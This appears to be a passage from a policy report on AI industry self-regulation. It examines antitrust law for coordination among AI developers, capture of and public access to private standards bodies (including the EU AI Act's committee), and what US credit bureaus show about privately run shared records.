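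Courts have allowed some cooperation between competitors whose product could not exist without it. Sports teams, for example, need common rules before they can play each other. AI companies have sold models for years without a common release schedule, so the comparison would not help them much.

Customers have already sued over the idea of AI companies slowing down together. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to do so, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in federal court in California (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). They say the alleged deal would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies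 asking Congress or the White House for regulation (*Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, Fortune, 2026).

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is showing that there was an agreement. Welcoming a rival's essay is weak evidence of one, and since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement before they can demand a defendant's documents. If the case gets that far, the plaintiffs could obtain emails and notes that public-records laws don't cover from talks between the companies. The judge could keep the most sensitive of them sealed.

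### Rules that cost rivals more

Safety rules can weaken competition even if nobody agrees to slow down. Economists call the tactic "raising rivals' costs." Suppose a compulsory evaluation costs $5 million per model. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on each evaluation, while a startup with $20 million would spend a quarter. The large company can still gain overall because it faces fewer competitors.

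Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, raised this worry three days after Amodei's essay. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson, giving his personal opinion and naming no company, said firms asking for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together were asking for "barriers to entry". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

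The timing gives the critics some support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wanted to slow, and a joint slowdown would tend to preserve the existing order. But a proposal that serves the company making it can still be right, and Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm from AI more likely.

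Antitrust law does little about companies that raise rivals' costs through legislation. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors have generally been free to lobby together for laws that hurt other businesses. If SAFA's founders persuaded Congress to make their tests compulsory, a startup that could not afford the tests would usually have no antitrust claim over the lobbying. The startup would have a better chance against a private rule that shut it out, and rivals have won antitrust cases against companies that rigged a standard.

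### Legal protection in return for a public notice

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to protect competitors who do research together, and later extended it to joint production and to standards organisations. Courts must judge the work the Act covers under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Department of Justice and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount.

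In return, the public gets a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that names the participants and describes their planned work in general terms. MLCommons has filed such notices. Under the Act, the rest of what participants submit is exempt from FOIA, so outsiders learn who is working together and roughly on what, but not what they have agreed.

The protection would cover much of what AI companies already do. Felstead thinks designing joint tests and exchanging technical benchmarks would probably qualify. The Act excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or supplies its products, so a joint pause would probably fall outside it. The Act protects people who are making or carrying out a contract, so it could leave out researchers who cooperate informally.

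Standards organisations have to meet a stricter test, because the Act covers only those whose procedures provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. SAFA would therefore have to give outsiders a real role to qualify, and its founders would still be unprotected. The benefit may be too small to change how they design it.

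The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. Its terms are also stricter, because federal officials must take part in the meetings and a full transcript goes to the Attorney General and the FTC. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment during the pandemic. The Act would fit Amodei's suggestion that the government mediate between the laboratories, although he also said that the government need not be in the room.

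### Whether companies need an exemption

Felstead is concerned that companies avoid useful cooperation because they cannot predict how the authorities will treat it. He suggests that Congress amend the research Act to allow safety pauses that follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also supports a narrow exemption for sharing information about frontier risks, modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law.

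Felstead's evidence that companies hold back comes largely from the companies. Anthropic, for example, told the government in 2024 that it wanted clearer rules. But companies have already cooperated a good deal without an exemption. The Forum's members share information, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. Felstead would reply that the uncertainty mainly discourages deeper cooperation, such as testing unreleased models. OpenAI's view that it needs no waiver further weakens his argument, at least for cooperation short of a pause.

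Antitrust specialists mostly oppose a special exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them in November about a coordinated slowdown. Most thought existing law could handle it, and many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another thought regulating in advance would be better than leaving the matter to developers. The Chamber is a business lobby, so its panel's reluctance to give companies more freedom is somewhat persuasive. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also argues that existing law leaves companies more room than the debate suggests.

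Companies currently lack that guidance. For 24 years the FTC and the Department of Justice had guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would normally leave alone. One zone covered companies with no more than 20% of a market between them, and another covered research that at least three independent efforts could rival. Neither would have helped the leading AI developers much. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and on 23 February 2026 asked for comments on replacements, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. In July the agencies were still working on the update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

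Companies can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter on a specific plan. The Department may say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to answer. Even after a favourable letter, the Department can change its mind and private parties can sue. For outsiders this may be the most informative route, because the Department generally makes the request and its answer public. Felstead suspects that AI companies have not asked for a letter because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off.

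European law gives standards bodies a more direct reason to be open. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standards agreement will normally be lawful if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can access the standard on fair terms. A closed body can still defend its agreement, but without that assurance.

### Tax filings, contracts and injury claims

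A US non-profit must show its annual tax return to anyone who asks. The return lists directors, senior pay, income, spending and grants, but a business league such as the Frontier Model Forum doesn't have to disclose publicly what each member paid. The organisation must state whether it keeps minutes of its board meetings, but it doesn't have to include the minutes. With extensions, a return can be filed more than ten months after the end of the year it covers. It can show that an industry body depends on a few large companies, or that its spending doesn't match its stated purpose, but disclosure alone doesn't prevent either.

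Contracts generally protect only the people who sign them. If a Forum member misused a rival's information, the rival might be able to sue, but a member of the public could not. Large customers have more leverage. A hospital system or state government can refuse to buy a model unless it sees the test results, even if an industry body has decided to keep them private. The FTC can also act against deceptive claims, so a developer that advertised its compliance with SAFA's rules while ignoring them would be taking a legal risk.

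Injured people can sue the developer, and following an industry rule is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did without them. A court could likewise find an AI company careless even if it met SAFA's threshold.

Sometimes the body that wrote the standard is also liable. In 1984 a heart patient in New Jersey contracted HIV from a blood transfusion. The American Association of Blood Banks, a private body whose standards most blood banks followed, had not recommended an available test that might have screened out infected donors. A jury held the association 30% responsible, and New Jersey's highest court upheld the verdict in 1996. Courts in other cases have been more reluctant to hold standards bodies liable. It would also be harder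 to link an injury to one threshold in an AI safety rule.

Ball would trade part of this check for oversight. He proposes letting developers choose to submit to private certifiers that the government authorises and supervises. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from injury claims over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, which could produce better methods than a single regulator would. But someone harmed by a criminal who used a certified model would lose the right to sue the developer over that misuse, and with it the chance to obtain the developer's internal documents in court. That person would have to rely on the government's supervision of the certifier and on whatever records the certifier had given the government.

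## What do standards organisations show about capture and public access?

Governments have been turning private safety rules into law for more than a century. Standards organisations therefore have a long record on the two problems that critics expect from AI industry bodies: members who shape rules to serve their own interests, and outsiders who cannot find out how a rule was made or even read it.

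### How a private standard becomes binding

A standard usually starts in a committee of volunteers, many of whom work for companies it will affect. They draft a text, ask for comments, respond to objections and vote. Most standards organisations aim for consensus rather than unanimity. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, define consensus as general agreement with no "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group, after an attempt to reconcile everyone's views (quoted in Mueller and Yoo).

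In the United States, a standard becomes binding when a government incorporates it by reference. The government's rule requires compliance with a particular edition but doesn't reprint the text. Since 1996, federal law has required agencies to use private consensus standards where practical. An agency normally proposes the incorporation through notice and comment, so the public can object to it, but by then the committee has finished writing the standard. If the standards organisation issues a new edition, the old one generally remains the law until the agency changes its rule.

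The European Union uses harmonised standards, which become effective in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks the private associations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that covers particular requirements of a law.
2. A technical committee drafts it. Its members are experts whom national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, appoint.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, in what is known as the enquiry, and vote on it.
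4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

From then on, the legal presumption of compliance applies, and a company that takes another route usually faces more work and less certainty. In both systems, a private committee writes the text and public officials decide whether to adopt it.

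### Hydrolevel: one letter on official paper

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) arose from a dispute over a boiler safety device. A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so the society's code, which forty-six states had adopted, required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold a device with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not shut the boiler down needlessly. In early 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

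John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who was an executive at an insurance company. The insurer's controlling owner bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

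The society's staff routinely sent the letter to Hardin, the subcommittee's chairman, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He treated his reply as "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. A staff member signed it without checking it and sent it out on the society's letterhead. In the reply, Hardin warned that a time delay gave "no positive assurance" against a dangerous water level. This didn't follow from the code, because a device placed high enough would cut the fuel in time even with a delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

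The society's own checks failed. In 1972 it sent Hydrolevel a clarification that the code did not ban time delays, but customers remained wary. After a newspaper reported the firm's troubles in 1974, a society committee investigated, never discovered James's part in the original letter, and commended him for his "forthright manner". His part became public only in March 1975, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months. By the time of the trial, it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

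*Standards and anti-competitive behavior* (Hoke, 2011) reports that McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. The society went to trial, arguing that it should not have to pay for volunteers who had acted for their own employers. The Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3. The majority reasoned that the reply had force only because of the society's reputation. It added that a standards organisation liable only for misconduct it had approved would have a reason not to look for it. Hoke puts the final judgment at $4.5 million and reports that standards organisations have since tightened their procedures for both writing and interpreting standards.

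Hardin and James caused the damage without changing the code. An AI self-regulator would face the same risk whenever it told a company whether a test or safeguard met its rules, because an answer to one company's question is likely to attract much less attention than a new rule.

### Allied Tube: 230 new voters

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt with little or no change. Many insurers and inspectors also reject products that fall outside it. In 1980 the Code allowed steel conduit, the tubing for electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed that the Code allow plastic too. There was a scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, but one of the association's expert panels approved the proposal. The proposal then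 needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, met other steel companies that January. They agreed to bring as many voters as they could, and Allied promised at least 100, according to the appeals court in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), the steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and attend, and paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Allied alone brought 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke.

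The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have passed by more than two to one without them. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel group had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

The jury also found that Allied had broken no rule of the association and had acted partly because it believed plastic conduit was unsafe, but it still held Allied liable for subverting the process. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued before the Supreme Court that governments copied the Code so routinely that influencing it was a form of lobbying, which is exempt from antitrust liability. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the association had no official authority and many of the people voting had a financial interest in the result. Following the association's rules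 was no defence, because they did not prevent members with such an interest from biasing the outcome.

The association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 Code, and for all buildings in 1987. That gradual approval suggests the worry about fire was serious, so Allied had both a real safety argument and a commercial motive. Leading AI developers who support strict rules are in a similar position. The jury found against Allied despite its sincerity, because it was judging how the company had won the vote.

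These two lawsuits show how capture can happen but not how often it does. Both cases became public because a rival had lost money and had reason to sue. If the members of an AI body agreed on a safety threshold that was too lax, no competitor would lose a sale, and the people at risk might never know that the committee had considered a stricter one.

### How commercial interest slows a committee

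Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured what happens when more companies have a stake in a standard. He started with a model in which each committee member backs a different design and only one can win. The member with the best design offers the others a concession, such as a cheap patent licence, and they accept it or hold out for another round. A member accepts when

π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV

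Here π(x, 0) is what the member gains from a standard of quality x that someone else designed, and b is what the winner loses by making the concession. γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that loss that the other member gains. βV is the value of holding out, discounted for the delay. Some delay is useful because the designs improve. But members hold out too long when the winner gains a private advantage and the other member gains less from a concession than the winner loses (γ below 1).

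Simcoe tested the idea on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards that run the internet. He analysed 2,601 drafts that were revised at least once, out of the 3,521 its working groups received between 1993 and 2003. To measure commercial interest, he calculated what share of the organisations on each group's e-mail list in the year before a draft appeared had dot-com or dot-net addresses. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

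A group with more companies might also be slow because its technical problem is harder. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with documents that the Task Force publishes through the same process but does not endorse as standards. Members have little reason to fight over those documents, so he attributed any link between company participation and delay in them to other causes, such as technical difficulty, and subtracted it from the link for standards.

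Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time it took to agree a standard. That share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months. The average standard took a little over two years. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer still, perhaps because those authors were less able or willing to make concessions. Simcoe published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2012.

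The result shows that commercial stakes delay agreement, but it doesn't show whose design wins. E-mail addresses are also a rough guide to motive. Companies want an internet standard in the end because their products have to work together, whereas an AI safety standard mainly adds costs, so a company that dislikes the likely result may welcome a delay.

### Who can read the finished standard

Standards organisations pay for much of their work by selling copies of their standards, so when a law incorporates a standard, a person may have to buy it to find out what the law requires. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, bought standards that US law had incorporated and posted them online for free. ASTM, which writes standards for materials and products, sued the non-profit for copyright infringement in 2013, together with the National Fire Protection Association and a society of heating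 and cooling engineers.

In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a non-profit's posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court found that the non-profit was informing people about the law without profiting from it. Copying whole standards was reasonable because the law had adopted them, and the standards organisations had no clear evidence that the free copies had reduced their sales.

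The ruling protects non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law, but it does not require anyone to post them. ASTM keeps its copyright, and the ruling does not cover standards that were never incorporated. An AI safety standard that companies followed only because customers or insurers demanded it could therefore stay behind a paywall.

The leading European case began in 2018, when Public.Resource.Org and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards. Three were about toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth was about nickel in items that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the EU Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was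 an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the law that applies to them.

The European ruling goes further in one respect, because it lets people demand harmonised standards from a public body, while the American one protects a private group that publishes them. It does not require the Commission to post every standard, though, and in late 2024 ISO and IEC went to court over the release of standards based on their own. The dispute matters for AI because European committees rely heavily on ISO and IEC standards. Most of the 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025 were adopted from those two bodies, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

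Neither ruling gives anyone a right to a committee's minutes. A parent can now obtain the limit for a chemical in a toy, but not any stricter limit the committee rejected or the names of those who opposed it.

### Who writes the standards for the EU AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They apply to systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of frontier models can for now rely on a code of practice that independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation in 2025.

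The committee's work is more political than that of most standards committees. A committee on biased software has to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, whereas a committee on toys can look up the dose at which a chemical becomes harmful. *Standardised bias?*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, describes the dilemma. The experts can settle such questions themselves, though they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, or they can seek agreement among groups with conflicting interests, which may be impossible while the science of detecting bias is unsettled.

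Outsiders have trouble finding out who these experts are. In written questions to the European Commission in December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, complained that JTC 21 published no minutes or list of participants and bound its members to confidentiality. The Commission answered in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations, and that participants are reminded of the code of conduct at the start of each meeting.

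The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had to identify the committee's members itself because there was no official list. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the committee as heavily skewed toward the technology industry. Of the 143 members the group found, 55% came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Euronews, 2025).

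The count covers fewer than half of the 300 or more experts. Business's share of the committee would be about 26% if everyone the group missed worked outside industry, and about 79% if they all worked in it. The count shows that business has a large presence, and its true share is probably somewhere in the middle, but nobody outside can check. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because the votes in steps 3 and 4 belong to national standards bodies rather than to the experts, and one well-prepared engineer can shape a draft more than five people who rarely attend. The secrecy also rules out a study like Simcoe's, which was possible only because the Task Force keeps its e-mails and drafts in public archives.

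Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman's letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, informed the Commission's president of the complaint. The inquiry concerns the Commission's own conduct because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's jurisdiction.

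The public can take part at one stage, the enquiry. ETUC explains that anyone from a CEN-CENELEC country can then comment on a draft, even without belonging to the national standards body. EU law also requires the standards organisations to provide for participation by trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses. These groups' European federations can join the discussions but have no vote.

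### Late standards and a moving deadline

JTC 21 missed the Commission's first deadline for the standards, April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and to let a standard skip its final vote if the enquiry vote was favourable. A new calendar in December set strict time limits on resolving comments, though ETUC noted that the dates could still change. These steps save time but disadvantage outsiders. Mueller and Yoo warn that short comment windows tend to shut out groups that lack the staff to respond quickly.

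Parts of the EU AI Act have been delayed while a committee writes the standards. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The requirement that some organisations assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it now applies from 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) estimates that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. By that estimate, companies will have too little time to apply any standard that was not ready by the start of December 2026.

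Kilian has interests on both sides of this question, since he sits on the board of the German AI industry association and runs a company that tests AI systems. Kilian and colleagues also complain that influence in the standards committees is unbalanced, and worry that compliance costs will keep startups out of the market. An industry representative and an anti-lobbying group therefore both think some participants have too much weight, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss as a campaign against business.

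If the standards do not arrive or are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" that carry the same legal presumption. It already drafts some supporting documents itself. In November it published a template for the rights assessment and invited comments until 15 January 2027.

### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can capture a standards body, but argue that the alternatives are worse. They first argue that agencies will struggle to hire enough new AI PhDs, who can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry. The necessary knowledge is also scattered across companies that use AI in different ways, and a standards committee can bring together experts from those companies without employing them.

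Their second point is that AI changes faster than the rules for it. EU lawmakers had spent more than a year on an AI Act that assumed each system would have a specific use when the release of ChatGPT forced them to revise it. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. In early 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with much less computing power, which cast doubt on using computing power as a test of risk.

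JTC 21's delays weaken the argument about speed, but Mueller and Yoo partly answer this by arguing that standards work best when they record methods people have already tried. In the 1980s ISO designed a complete set of network standards in advance, with the support of many governments, and lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which wanted working software first. By this reasoning, the EU asked for AI standards too early, and a faster committee might only have produced worse ones. But some safety limits have to exist before anyone has experience of the danger. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this, but reply that an unproven standard may give only an illusion of safety.

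Public agencies can be captured too. Mueller and Yoo cite a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the agency as public-interest groups did. They add that AI companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and the firms that build on their models, have different interests and can check one another. The conduit case supports this point, since a plastics company challenged the steel companies. But this check is weaker in a body like the Frontier Model Forum, whose members all develop frontier models.

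Mueller and Yoo also expect the threat of regulation to keep private standards strict, since companies that write weak ones make a law more likely. But Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies use safety testing, among other techniques, to steer regulators toward voluntary standards that industry controls, though they do not claim that the tests are useless. In 2024, for example, Amodei argued that the science of testing was too new for lawmakers to be very prescriptive. If lawmakers wait because of work on private standards, that work also weakens the threat that was supposed to keep those standards strict.

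### Do balance rules work?

Standards organisations try to prevent capture with rules on who sits on a committee and how it decides. ANSI, which accredits American standards organisations, has traditionally treated a committee on safety standards as balanced only if no single interest group holds more than a third of the seats. But committee membership did not decide the outcome in either of the American cases. Hardin kept his reply from his subcommittee, and the steel companies lost in the expert panel but won at a general meeting that anyone could pay to join. A balance rule has to cover every stage at which someone can change the result, including the interpretation of the standard.

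Consensus doesn't guarantee balance either. Mueller and Yoo imagine a committee in which civil society groups hold 15% of the places and most of them object to a proposal. The committee can still declare a consensus if nearly all the other members agree and have made a genuine effort to answer the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group, so that companies could not use a majority to override everyone else.

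That rule would protect the public's representatives, but it would also give every other group a veto. Steel manufacturers with enough weight in the industry group could have used it to keep plastic conduit out of the Code without recruiting anyone. Even Allied's lawyer conceded that the company would have had no lobbying defence if the association's rules had given steel manufacturers a veto. In an AI committee, civil society groups could block a weak safety standard and developers could block a strong one. Either veto would leave companies without a standard, which some would prefer, unless a public authority can write the rule itself, as the Commission can under the AI Act.

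## What do credit bureaus show about privately run shared records?

Credit bureaus keep records about people, whereas most standards govern products. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people read their own records, dispute them and sue over them, but public-records law gives them no access to the bureaus' internal papers. American credit reporting is therefore a long-running test of how far individual rights can substitute for public access to a private system.

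### One format and three sets of files

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion each hold files on more than 200 million Americans. Nearly 15,000 lenders, debt collectors and other "furnishers" send data to these bureaus, according to the *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022) from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Lenders use the files, and landlords and employers may also check them before accepting a tenant or hiring someone.

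Furnishers use a common format, Metro 2, written by the bureaus' trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA). It has codes and fields for information such as the balance, the account's status and each month's payment. The format limits what a lender can learn. For example, a customer who refuses to pay for goods that never arrived appears as a customer who hasn't paid, perhaps with a code that marks the debt as disputed.

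No law requires lenders to report to the credit bureaus, but those that do must use the bureaus' format. The bureaus stopped accepting data in an older version of that format in 2015, after a settlement with New York's attorney general. When Congress told lenders in 2020 to keep reporting many borrowers as up to date during pandemic relief, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA) advised them on which codes to use. A private association's manual thus helped determine how an act of Congress was reflected in people's credit files.

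### What lenders and borrowers gain

A lender who knows nothing about an applicant has to charge enough to cover the chance of not being repaid. Reliable borrowers then pay for unreliable ones, or give up on borrowing. A shared file helps the lender tell reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. It also gives people a reason to repay, because other lenders will see a default.

Cross-country research supports this. Jappelli and Pagano (2002), in *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, found that banks lent more relative to the size of the economy, and faced less credit risk, in countries where lenders shared information. Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer (2007), in *Private Credit in 129 Countries*, found a similar link, which was stronger in poorer countries. Lending also rose after countries improved their information sharing. But a country that sets up a credit register may also be reforming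 its banks, so the register may not account for the whole increase.

Jappelli and Pagano found the benefits whether a private bureau or a public register ran the system. This suggests that the gains come from pooling the information and do not depend on private control.

Pooling records can also make lenders act together when none of them has learned anything new. In 1998 Argentina expanded its public credit register, which forced banks to reveal their poor ratings of some firms to one another. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (*Public Information and Coordination*, 2011) found that banks cut their lending to firms they had already rated badly, because they expected other banks to react to the ratings.

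### A $220 debt, from bill to answer

One complaint in the CFPB's 2022 report concerns a couple who changed service providers in 2019. The old provider said they still owed $220. The couple said it could not produce a statement showing the charge, and that their online account showed a balance of zero. The provider passed the debt to a collection agency, which reported it to a bureau.

A dispute like theirs normally goes through these steps:

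1. The consumer writes to the bureau, which usually has 30 days to conduct a "reasonable reinvestigation". It can refuse if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous, but it has to tell the consumer.
2. The bureau turns the letter into a standard electronic form with a dispute code, such as the one for a disputed balance. It can add a short text and, since 2013, copies of the consumer's documents.
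3. The form travels to the furnisher through e-OSCAR, a system that the three bureaus and a smaller one, Innovis, own together.
4. The furnisher checks its records and replies that the entry is right, or that the bureau should change or delete it.
5. The bureau tells the consumer the result. A consumer who still disagrees can add a short statement to the file, complain to the CFPB or sue.

Step 4 is a weak point when a collection agency has taken over a debt. The agency recorded $220 because the provider gave it that figure. If the agency only compares the bureau's entry with its own record, the two will match even if the provider was wrong. The law requires a furnisher to investigate, but the code doesn't specify how thoroughly.

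The couple paid the $220 "to make this go away" and said the episode had lowered their credit score by more than 60 points. The bureau kept the entry. This is only the couple's account, and they may have owed the money. But they could not get anyone to show them the charge, and paying was easier than continuing to argue.

The CFPB reported in 2012 that the bureaus passed about 85% of disputes to furnishers and settled the rest themselves. The National Consumer Law Center, a group of consumer lawyers, has criticised the system's reliance on automation since 2009, most recently at length in *Automated Injustice Redux* (2019). In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian for failing to investigate disputes properly, according to *e-OSCAR*, a page by Cento Law, a firm that represents consumers. Codes help sort the millions of disputes the system handles, but there is a risk that sorting replaces investigation.

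### How often the files are wrong

The best baseline is a study the FTC sent to Congress in December 2012. The FTC asked 1,001 randomly selected consumers to review their reports from all three bureaus with a trained helper, almost 3,000 reports in total. Those who found a possible error that mattered could dispute it in the usual way. FICO, which produces the most widely used credit score, rescored the reports, and researchers compared the scores before and after the disputes.

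| Outcome | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Found at least one error that might affect their score | 26% |
| Disputed an error and had at least one report changed | 21% |
| Had a change in score as a result | 13% |
| Had an error serious enough that it could have led to worse loan terms | 5% |

The first and last figures also appear in Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013), a law firm's summary. Both sides of the debate could use the results. Slides held by the Utah Legislature present the same study as showing that 97.8% of reports are materially accurate. This is compatible with the 5% figure, because 97.8% is a share of reports and 5% is a share of people. Each person has three reports, and a serious error may be in only one. The share of people is more useful to borrowers, since they can't choose which bureau a lender will consult. If the 5%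 held for 200 million people, about ten million would have had a serious error.

The study could have missed errors that participants didn't recognise or that the bureaus refused to correct. In a 2015 follow-up with 121 participants whose disputes were unresolved, the FTC found that almost 70% still thought at least some of the disputed information was wrong. Half of that group planned to drop their disputes.

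Newer findings are less rigorous. In 2021 the magazine Consumer Reports had nearly 6,000 volunteers check their credit reports, and 34% found at least one error. In a similar exercise in 2024, 44% did. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, and many of the errors were in personal details such as old addresses, so the rise from 26% to 44% doesn't show that the files have become less accurate.

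Consumers can't find some errors by checking their credit files. In 2022, a coding mistake caused Equifax to send lenders wrong scores for about three weeks. Equifax said the underlying reports were unaffected, so consumers who checked theirs would not have found the error. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the error, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

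### What happened to the complaints

A 2003 law requires the bureaus to review certain complaints that the government forwards to them, mainly from people who say they have already disputed an error. The bureaus must report what they did, and the government must report to Congress every year. Between 2004 and 2007, when the FTC ran the scheme, consumers got the result they wanted on 10,600 of about 17,000 disputed items.

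The CFPB's 2022 report found that by 2021 the bureaus were reporting relief, usually a change to the consumer's file, in fewer than 2% of complaints, down from nearly 25% in 2019. From about April 2020, they answered roughly half of the complaints the law covers by saying that they suspected a third party was involved and that they would do nothing further.

The 2% figure counts only the relief that the bureaus reported. They sent some complaints to their ordinary dispute channels and never told the CFPB the outcome, so the true rate was probably higher. The bureaus argued that many complaints were attempts to remove accurate but unflattering information, often with help from credit-repair firms. Some certainly were, and the CFPB has sued credit-repair firms. But the CFPB concluded that the bureaus were guessing at who had written the complaints, and that people with real errors got no answer.

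The CFPB also asked each bureau whether it had a record of an earlier dispute. In 2020 Equifax said yes for about 70% of these complaints, Experian for 20% and TransUnion for 7%. More than 85% of the complaints came from people who had complained about more than one bureau, so the difference probably came from how each company handled its records rather than from who complained. An outsider could make this comparison only because the law required all three companies to answer the same question.

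Publication had an effect. By 2022, TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023). Equifax still reported no relief, but its written answers suggested a similar rate. The CFPB could also press the companies through examinations and lawsuits, so publication may not explain all of the change.

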